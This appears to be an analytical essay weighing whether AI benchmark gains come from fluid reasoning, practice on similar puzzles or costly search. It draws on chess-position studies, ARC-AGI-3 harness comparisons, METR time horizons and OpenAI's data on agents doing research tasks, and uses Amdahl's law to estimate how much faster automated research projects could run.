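Reasoning removed the most centipawn loss on the artificial positions because GPT-5 played them so badly without it. With minimal reasoning, it made an illegal move in 65% of them, each counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, and reasoning turned most of those into legal moves. The familiar positions had only 56 centipawns of loss to remove. As a percentage, however, the improvement was smallest on the artificial positions, since GPT-5 still made illegal moves in 12% of them and its legal moves lost 186 centipawns on average.

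Pleiss and colleagues prefer to measure the benefit of reasoning as a percentage reduction in loss. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar chess position and 17,000 on an artificial one, and each 1,000 tokens cut the loss by 22.5% and 3.8% respectively. They infer that chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation. Measured in centipawns, however, 1,000 tokens saved about 13 on familiar positions and 33 on artificial ones, so reasoning looks most useful where memory helps least. When the initial loss is large, an improvement can look small as a percentage but large in centipawns, so the data don't settle whether chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation.

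The comparison across generations has a similar weakness, because it leaves out reasoning, which produced most of the progress on unfamiliar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% on familiar positions but by only 6% on artificial ones, and Pleiss and colleagues conclude that newer models have mostly improved at recall. But moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's loss on artificial positions by about two-thirds.

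### How much of the failure is about unfamiliarity?

Besides being unfamiliar, the artificial positions have the side to move in check 54% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the familiar positions, and a player in check has few legal moves. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 22% of the artificial positions where it was in check but in only about 1% of the others, so its remaining problem was mostly noticing or answering checks. Weaker models failed more broadly. Even with no check on the board, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33% on near-familiar positions to 52% on artificial ones.

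Artificial positions may also be harder to play well. Leela Chess Zero, which had two seconds a move to search, never played an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns depending on the set of positions.

Claude's 72% illegal-move rate overstates its failure. In 40% of the artificial positions, it ignored an instruction to give only its answer, began reasoning in writing and reached the 1,024-token limit. Pleiss and colleagues counted answers as illegal if they were cut off before giving a legal move. Excluding the truncated answers, the rate is 54%, but Claude may have started writing on the harder positions, so neither figure is a reliable estimate. The newest models in the study also ran only on their lowest reasoning settings, and developers have since replaced all of those models.

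The study has no human baseline. Pleiss and colleagues argue that people would be slower on strange positions but would still follow the rules. They cite an experiment in which chess players spotted double checks with an error rate under 1%, even when letters replaced the usual symbols. That task was simplified, though, and people normally look at a board, while the models had to reconstruct it from a line of text in a single notation. Strange positions produce strange text, so some of the models' errors may have come from misreading the position.

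People also do worse with unfamiliar formats. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, turned matrix puzzles like Raven's into strings of characters. Nine people averaged 43% on the multiple-choice version, while people in an earlier study averaged 81% with pictures. The string puzzles may have been harder in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to assume people would find artificial chess positions easy when presented as text.

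In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 models played whole games of chess against an opponent that moved at random, and they could ask for a list of the legal moves. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Much of that difference had little to do with chess, because the models without reasoning forfeited 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions for making a move. Even o3, on its low setting, was rated only about 758 against a chess engine, slightly above the average player on a popular website.

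None of these researchers could control what the models had learned. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, controlled this by training three versions of a very small language model (25 million parameters) to name the best move in a chess position. One, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, found the right move 81.7% of the time in new checkmate puzzles. Another, trained on positions from full games between copies of Stockfish, found it 2.2% of the time, and only 28% of its moves were legal, compared with 98.5% for the first.

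Too little data could by itself explain the second version's failure, so the result may not show that knowledge fails to transfer from games to puzzles. The second version had only 54,681 positions to learn from, about 240 times fewer than the first. Its training run was long enough to show it each position thousands of times, which encourages a network to memorise.

Tang's comparison with larger models is more informative. The puzzle-trained version of the small model beat ChessGPT, which is more than a hundred times its size and was trained on chess games, puzzles and commentary. ChessGPT found the right move 28% of the time. But the small model can't explain a move or discuss an opening, so a high score on a well-practised kind of problem is weak evidence of what else a model can do.

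### Puzzles with a new rule every time

The chess studies used strange positions, but in a game whose rules every model has read. ARC-AGI, the series of tests that grew out of Chollet's puzzles, changes the rules with each task. In the first version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape or reflect a pattern across a line.

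Chollet tried to design the puzzles so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. They require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so an educated adult has little advantage over a child. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one shouldn't solve the next. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also scores models on puzzles it doesn't publish.

An early version of o3 nevertheless scored about 75% on ARC-AGI-1, at roughly $200 a puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but left out puzzles that a brute-force search could solve, and it often combined several rules in one puzzle. The winning entry in that year's competition, which limited entrants' computation, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's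 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover this by trying actions and watching what changes. A model therefore has to decide what to find out, as well as draw conclusions from examples that someone else chose.

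The scoring is unusually severe. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human standard for each game was the second-best of ten first-time players, and that a model's score on each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that completes every level in twice as many actions as the human standard scores 25%, and one that takes four times as many scores about 6%. So a slow model can quadruple its score by halving the number of actions it takes, without completing any level that it couldn't complete before. The very low scores at launch also don't mean that models understood almost nothing.

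Even so, the scores rose quickly. The best score at launch was 0.37%, which ARC Prize revised to 0.5% in April. By the summer Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5%, as the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The table shows the later scores. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness is the same for every developer, while the others use a developer's own tools for managing a long session.

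| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% (Strands Agents' own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% (ARC Prize's test) |

The Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, published its figure for Opus 5 afterwards. Nobody independent appears to have checked that figure, and a harness can contain hints about the games. Researchers at Duke University had earlier shown that, with a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

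### Memory and reasoning

The gap between the two columns comes mostly from a difference in memory. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, the harness discarded its reasoning after every action, so the model had to keep relearning what it had already worked out. OpenAI then ran it with two general settings, one that kept the reasoning between moves and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

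The 38.3% and 7.8% scores probably don't cover the same games, since the first is almost five times the second and OpenAI claims only to have tripled its score. Chollet still accepted the method. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but not to settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The effect is clearer with Astra because ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7% there at maximum reasoning effort, but 96.7% with OpenAI's memory tools, even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if they came from the same test.

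This supports the view, raised in the debate over Tyre's argument, that some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of memory. It also makes the rise in the first column harder to interpret, because better note-taking would raise a model's score in the standard harness even if its reasoning hadn't changed. ARC Prize found Astra's notes exceptionally precise and dense. They recorded objects, positions and planned moves in a shorthand Astra had devised for the game.

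Note-taking can't fully explain Astra's advantage over Sol, because Astra also did far better when both had OpenAI's memory tools. Other plausible explanations are better fluid reasoning, practice on similar puzzles, and more search.

### Did the models reason better?

ARC Prize attributes Astra's performance to better reasoning. Its best evidence is that Astra, with the memory tools and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model infers how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

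Learning an unknown game in fewer moves than a person comes close to what Chollet means by fluid intelligence. But the comparison somewhat favors Astra. The human players were members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for puzzle-solving ability, and they had no scratch pad. Beating the median player is also easier than beating the second-best of ten. And Chollet's definition requires equal prior knowledge and practice, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

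### Or had they practised?

Models have shown signs of knowing the ARC format for some time. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received one puzzle as a grid of digits, yet wrote in its reasoning about a magenta square on green. In ARC's usual colour scheme, 6 is magenta and 3 is green, but nothing in the puzzle gave the colours. This suggests that the model had seen many similar puzzles, though not necessarily that one.

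Opus 5 is a more serious case because Anthropic developed it after ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar home-made games. The Decoder compares the model's results on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its Witness score was about the same as those of Kimi K3 and Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

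Opus 5 stated the rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them from interaction. It must have recognised the type of game. But Witness is one researcher's test, and the newer model's worse result on a single game could be chance. Ning himself says the pattern is consistent with training on that genre of puzzle but can't show what Anthropic trained on.

ARC Prize scores models on games it hasn't published, so this kind of practice is different from memorising answers. A model that has played thousands of invented games might learn to test each control once, look for walls, guess at a goal and write down what changed. These habits would help in almost any small game with fixed rules, but they would still be crystallised skills.

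Tyre's argument would be stronger if practice on one set of games could replace fluid reasoning on new games of the same general kind. A model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its release. The Witness result, if it holds up, would weaken the part of his argument that needs an AI to combine practised skills in ways it hasn't practised.

### Or did they search harder?

A system can also solve unfamiliar problems by trying many possibilities. In Tang's study, RedPajama, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, found the right move in 1.2% of chess puzzle positions. When a program rejected its bad moves, listed the legal ones and allowed the model up to ten attempts, it found the right move in 21.2%. But picking ten different moves at random from a list of 40 would find the one right move 25% of the time, so most of the improvement may have come from the checking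 program.

Early successes on ARC looked a little like this. o3 used $200 of computation per puzzle on problems that people often solve at a glance. Prices then fell while the puzzles got harder. GPT-5.5, a leading model on ARC-AGI-2 in mid-2026, cost $1.87 a puzzle. That still paid for roughly 40,000 to 60,000 tokens of reasoning, about half the length of a short novel, so the models still weren't solving the puzzles at a glance.

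Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness was also its cheapest. The model scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort for $26,098, and 35.2% with no reasoning effort for $49,791. Scores didn't rise steadily with effort, since the low setting did worst, at 17.5%. If the high score had come from more search, the best run should have been among the most expensive. It was most likely the cheapest because a model that works out the rules sooner finishes the game in fewer turns.

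People are still much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. Since 25 of the 135 games are public, the hidden set Astra played had at most 110. The run in which it scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or at least $171 a game, nearly ten times the roughly $18 paid to a person who completed one.

The action counts rule out blind trial and error inside the game, but not search inside the model's reasoning, because thinking doesn't count as an action. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote its own search programs. For the maze, it wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and compared its predictions with what happened. The search came after Astra had worked out some of the rules, and a route-finder is useless until the player knows which squares are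 walls.

So costly search explains some of the early ARC scores better than it explains the recent ones. The falling costs don't help us choose between the other two explanations, because a model would need less computation whether it reasoned better or had learned through practice to search less, as the Hex programs did.

### Can freshly made puzzles settle it?

One way to avoid testing a model on familiar puzzles is to make new ones for every test. For *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote two programs for each of 36 kinds of grid puzzle. One generates as many new puzzles as a tester wants, and the other solves them. The programs can also make a puzzle longer without changing its rule, for instance by moving a shape 30 squares instead of one.

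A model that has understood the rule "move the shape right until it reaches the wall" should solve the long version of a puzzle as well as the short one, but many models didn't. Accuracy fell as puzzles became more complex, and it was lower on rules that need several steps than on simple rules about size and number. Every model failed on some puzzles based on physical ideas such as gravity and reflection. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the rest but also struggled with the hardest rules.

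These models are now old. A wrong answer on a large grid may be a copying error by a model that found the right rule, and puzzles about gravity also test knowledge of physics. A more basic limit is that the generator makes new puzzles from old rules. A model trained on its output could do very well on puzzles it had never seen and still fail on puzzles that use a 37th rule.

Haznitrama and colleagues used tests that psychologists designed to isolate particular abilities. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and the rule changes without warning once the player has learned it. The player can find the current rule only from feedback, so a remembered answer doesn't help. Many of the ten models tested performed within the human range. When the cards were pictures, the weaker models usually found the rule but then stopped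 following it or returned to one they had already ruled out.

On text versions of the tests, the best models matched or beat a small group of people, but scores dropped sharply when the same kinds of problem were presented as pictures. In a test that involved searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image, though the text added no new information. The answer format also affected scores on identical string puzzles. GPT-5 did better when it wrote its own answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 did much better when it chose from a list. A low score on a test of fluid reasoning may therefore reflect trouble reading the problem, and a high score may depend on a format that happens to suit the model.

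The card test's three sorting rules have been in textbooks for decades, so a model may know from the start that the answer is colour, shape or number. A version with rules that nobody has used before would come closer to what Pleiss and colleagues and ARC Prize want to measure.

### Telling the explanations apart

To distinguish reasoning from practice and search, a test has to change one of them at a time, so that the three explanations predict different results.

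| Change to the test | Better fluid reasoning | Practice on similar puzzles | Costly search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of puzzle, equally hard for people | Score holds up | Score falls | Score holds up if the model can check its attempts |
| The same puzzles with much less computation | Moderate fall | Little change | Steep fall |
| A new model, trained after the puzzle format became public | Gains on many kinds of puzzle | Gains mainly on that format | Little gain at equal computation |

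The first row is the hardest to set up. The puzzles need new rules as well as new details, and people who haven't seen them have to try them with the same interface and notes as the models, to establish which puzzles are equally hard. The chess study lacks this step. Each kind of puzzle should also come in short and long versions, to distinguish models that find the rule but make mistakes applying it from models that never find it. Every model also needs a working memory, because otherwise the test will measure the harness rather than the model.

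Such a test is useful only briefly, because once developers know the format, they can generate practice material for it, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The testers would need to keep new kinds of puzzle in reserve and use each kind for only one round.

Researchers with an open model could learn more by controlling what it practises. They could train one copy on thousands of invented games and another, for just as long, on unrelated tasks, then test both on new games that differ more and more from the training games. If the first copy lost its advantage as soon as the rules combined in an unfamiliar way, practising many skills would still leave large gaps in what a model could do. If the advantage lasted well beyond the games it had practised, developers could prepare models for many unfamiliar tasks through practice alone.

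## How much research and engineering work can be done without fluid reasoning?

A system that does badly on unfamiliar problems could still do most of a research project if most of the project is familiar. Tyre believes this is true of nearly all jobs. To check whether it is true of research and engineering, we can divide a project into steps and identify which need judgement in new situations and which AI agents already handle. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor, and work through many steps without waiting for a person.

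### The steps of a research project

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from a language model's training data makes the model better at arithmetic. She can do much of this project with stored skill. She has to write a program that finds duplicates, which many programmers have done before, then start the training runs and watch for crashes. If the model's error suddenly jumps halfway through a run, she has to find the fault, which an experienced engineer has probably seen before. When she writes up the method, she follows conventions that any regular reader of papers knows.

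Other steps depend more on judgement. Before she starts, she has to decide whether anyone has already answered the question, whether she has enough computing power to answer it, and whether the answer would matter. While designing the experiment, she should notice that removing duplicates also leaves less text, so any change in arithmetic performance might come from the smaller data set. If the score rises by two percentage points, she has to decide whether this is chance, a real effect, or a sign that the duplicated pages were full of wrong sums. Training in experimental design helps with all this, but no course can cover every way a particular experiment may give a misleading result.

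The routine steps probably take most of the time. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US universities and research funders, academics with federal grants estimated that they spent about 44% of their research time on proposals, reports and other requirements. The remaining time also has to cover programming, running experiments and debugging.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research more finely, into over sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses this scheme to classify what the company's researchers ask of coding agents. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs then grew strongly, but in August high-level planning was still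 a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Planning takes few words, so measuring it by the amount of text understates it.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents completed different kinds of tasks on their own. The table also includes figures from the same report that were published in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the broader categories may include the narrower ones.

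| Kind of task at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

This order doesn't follow a division between routine work and judgement. Analysis, which involves interpretation, comes fourth, ahead of code for running finished models, which is ordinary engineering and comes last. Task length may be one reason, since an agent can answer a question in minutes but might need days to change a large system. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's internal code is private, so pretraining may have included little code like it. If so, the agents lack relevant knowledge, and the low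 score is poor evidence about their reasoning.

Nine developers of ZGCM-1, an open language model for mathematics and web search, rated their own agents on 11 kinds of task, using a five-level scale (*ZGCM-1*, 2026). At level 4, the AI works independently towards goals people have set, and at level 5 it also chooses the goals. The team put experimentation and deployment engineering at level 4, the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2, and everything else at level 3. No contributor rated either kind of design above level 3. The ratings are one team's impressions, and deploying a small research model is much easier than running ChatGPT, which may explain why the deployment rating disagrees with OpenAI's figures. Both sources show agents doing well at monitoring.

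### Research taste

"Taste" is researchers' word for the ability to judge, before the evidence is in, which questions, ideas and results deserve more work. It matters because most ideas fail and testing them costs money. OpenAI's staff told the company that agents still lack taste, and some complained of "AI slop" that needs close review, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

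OpenAI also asked who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the idea was his own but worked only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections, and people may prefer to remember an idea as theirs. But the same staff are not hostile to the tools. In another poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

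METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

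Much of a senior researcher's taste may be crystallised knowledge rather than fluid reasoning. She has watched many projects fail and recognises a bad idea much as a chess master recognises a bad move. If so, a model could learn taste from enough cases, but those cases are hard to collect. A coding model can attempt a problem a thousand times in an afternoon and learn from the test results. A thousand research questions that each need a month of experiments would take 83 years one after another, or a huge amount of computation in parallel. Examples from published papers are easier to collect, but failed projects seldom become papers.

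We can't tell from current models' weak research taste whether they lack fluid reasoning or suitable practice. One OpenAI researcher thought he was still better than the agents at picking ideas, but he had no confidence that this would last.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure avoids sorting tasks by the kind of thinking they need, and ranks them by how long they take people. Researchers first record how long skilled people need for each of many tasks, most of them in software. They then run a model on the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success changes with length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance equals a chosen value, usually 50%, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains. The fitted curve has the form

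chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model works for five hours. It may finish in ten minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at the start of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She warns against taking the 12 hours literally. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress. It is this wide because the suite had few very long tasks, and METR's staff had often guessed how long those would take people instead of timing anyone. According to METR's *February 2026 progress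 report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. By May, METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure still depends partly on estimates of how long the tasks take people, so the figures of 12 hours and five hours are better established, even though they describe older models.

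More long tasks would narrow the wide intervals, but other weaknesses would remain. Automated tests need tasks with clear instructions and a clear result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that success on such tasks transfers poorly to messy work. Its example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, but the economic effects of AI stayed small.

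The main difficulty in using METR's time horizons to judge whether knowledge can replace reasoning is that the human times include time spent learning. METR's figures come from generally skilled people, and someone who already knows the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Suppose a contractor takes ten hours to fix a fault in an unfamiliar database program and spends nine of them reading its documentation. A model that learned the documentation in pretraining only has to do the work of the last hour. Its success would count as a ten-hour task, even though it showed more knowledge than the contractor but no more reasoning. We would therefore expect horizons to rise if Tyre is right, but we can't tell from them how much of the rise comes from better reasoning.

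### The same measure inside AI companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares the METR chart with what agents do for researchers at OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, and extrapolations to newer models are 33 to 41 times the OpenAI and Google figures. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

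The choice of 80% matters a lot here. OpenAI published success rates for tasks in two ranges of length. METR's formula can convert those rates into rough time horizons if we take the middles of the ranges to be about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
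| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. These estimates are crude because they rest on only two data points for each month. The 80% estimate is especially crude because it lies far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. Still, the estimates suggest that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones.

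One explanation is that some requests fail however long the task is, because the researcher asked for something ambiguous or a tool broke. If 15% of requests fail for these reasons, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, but it is uncertain how much to raise it. OpenAI warns that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, which could raise or lower the success rates.

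At a 50% success rate, the disagreement with METR is smaller. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times OpenAI's implied 2.2 hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know its systems, and such people are ten times faster than METR's contractors, expertise explains most of that gap. But ten is the top of the range, so some of the gap probably exists because real work is harder than a benchmark. In a company, fully completing a task may also depend on things nobody wrote into the request.

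### Are long tasks chains of short ones?

If a week-long task is just a few hundred routine steps in a row, an AI with weak fluid reasoning could complete it by becoming more reliable at each step. But if people succeed at week-long tasks because they learn along the way, better reliability won't be enough.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple version of the first view, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Doubling the length of the task then squares the agent's chance of success. OpenAI's October figure was a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, which would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual rate was 13%.

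Agents do better on long tasks than they would if every step carried the same risk of failure. They may notice and repair some of their mistakes. Tasks also differ, and an agent that can do a certain kind of task at all may be able to do it at almost any length. The pattern could also come from how researchers choose tasks, since they are unlikely to give an agent eight hours of work that they expect it to ruin. All three explanations are compatible with weak fluid reasoning, and none requires the agent to learn much during the task.

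People learn during long projects. In the first week, an engineer might discover that a colleague's program silently drops the last few records of every file. Six weeks later, when a total comes out slightly too low, she knows where to look. An agent with frozen weights can do the same only if the discovery is still in its context or its notes. Better memory tools will help with facts like this, as they helped models play the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. They may help less with a feel for how the whole system behaves, which the engineer couldn't write down.

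OpenAI's September report gives some evidence that agents can't yet complete long tasks alone. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention. It's unclear from the report whether people mostly supplied missing facts, which would suggest that the agents lacked knowledge, or corrected bad decisions, which would suggest that they lacked judgement. If a person spends only ten minutes rescuing a six-hour task and doesn't have to watch the rest, the agent has still worked alone for about 97% of the time.

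How often people have to step in also depends on where the routine tasks fall in the sequence of work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) puts each occupation's tasks in order and measures how scattered the ones suited to AI are. If an agent can do the first eight of ten tasks and a person does the last two, the work changes hands once. If the person's tasks are the third and seventh instead, it changes hands four times, and each time someone has to check it and explain what comes next. The paper finds that 93% of 872 US occupations include at least one task that AI could help with, and 64% include at least one that people already have AI carry out. These percentages are high partly because an occupation needs only one such task to be counted.

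### What agents have finished so far

Some of the largest completed projects support Tyre. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used AI agents to port it to another programming language. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, an average of almost 49,000 lines a day. A port suits a system with great skill and weak fluid reasoning because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and developers can run both on the same input to check that they agree. The people who first wrote Bun had to make the design decisions that the port copied.

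Anthropic's figures cover a wider range of work. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures describe Anthropic's own product, and the company used its own models to rate who was leading. The first figure counts only code, so if a researcher spends a day deciding what to change and Claude writes the change in ten minutes, the work counts as fully automated.

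Working outside the companies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are very few, and an author who has already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, this is the outcome we would expect if the agents had the stored skill to do the engineering but lacked the judgement to produce good research.

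The same gap appears in ordinary software. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Developers may be writing code that nobody needs, or other steps may be holding up releases.

### How much faster would a whole project go?

Amdahl's law gives the speed of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, but it applies to any sequence of steps. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

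overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 of them instant. The other 20 remain, so the project runs five times faster.

| Share of work automated | Speed of the automated part | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | instant | 5 times faster |
| 95% | instant | 20 times faster |
| 80% | 10 times faster | 3.6 times faster |
| 95% | 10 times faster | 6.9 times faster |

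Once the routine work is instant, the project takes only as long as the work left for people. Raising the automated share from 80% to 95% makes the project four times faster again, because the work left for people shrinks from 20 days to five. An AI that writes code ten times better than today's would not shorten the project if people spent all of those 20 days choosing questions and interpreting results. In its September report, OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

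The law can be used in reverse to estimate coding's share of the work from the software study's results. If coding became 2.8 times as fast, nothing else changed, and releases came out 1.3 times as fast, then coding was originally about 36% of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough because more activity isn't the same as faster coding, and the 180% increase in activity was the largest effect in the study.

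Checking AI's work also slows projects down. TechRadar notes that at OpenAI, work that agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster, the whole project runs 3.6 times faster. But if reviewing the AI's output takes a quarter of the time that part of the project used to take, the overall speedup falls to 2.1 times.

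Experiments also take time that no amount of thinking can remove. Suppose the 100 days consist of 60 days of work and 40 days of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI does 80% of the work instantly, 12 days of work and 40 of waiting remain, so the project is 1.9 times faster. At 95% it is 2.3 times faster, and at 100% it is still only 2.5 times faster. In biology, waiting is often a larger share of the time because cells and animals take time to grow.

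Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by running experiments in parallel, if they have enough computers, or by working on a second project during the first one's training runs. They can also look for a smaller experiment that answers the same question, though finding one takes research taste. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing capacity had also grown, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase.

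According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's overall pace of AI research had very roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

### Can experts use the time they save?

Tyre has two replies to the claim that the remaining steps will hold everything up. The first is that a vast memory of past cases could replace much of the reasoning experts do on the job.

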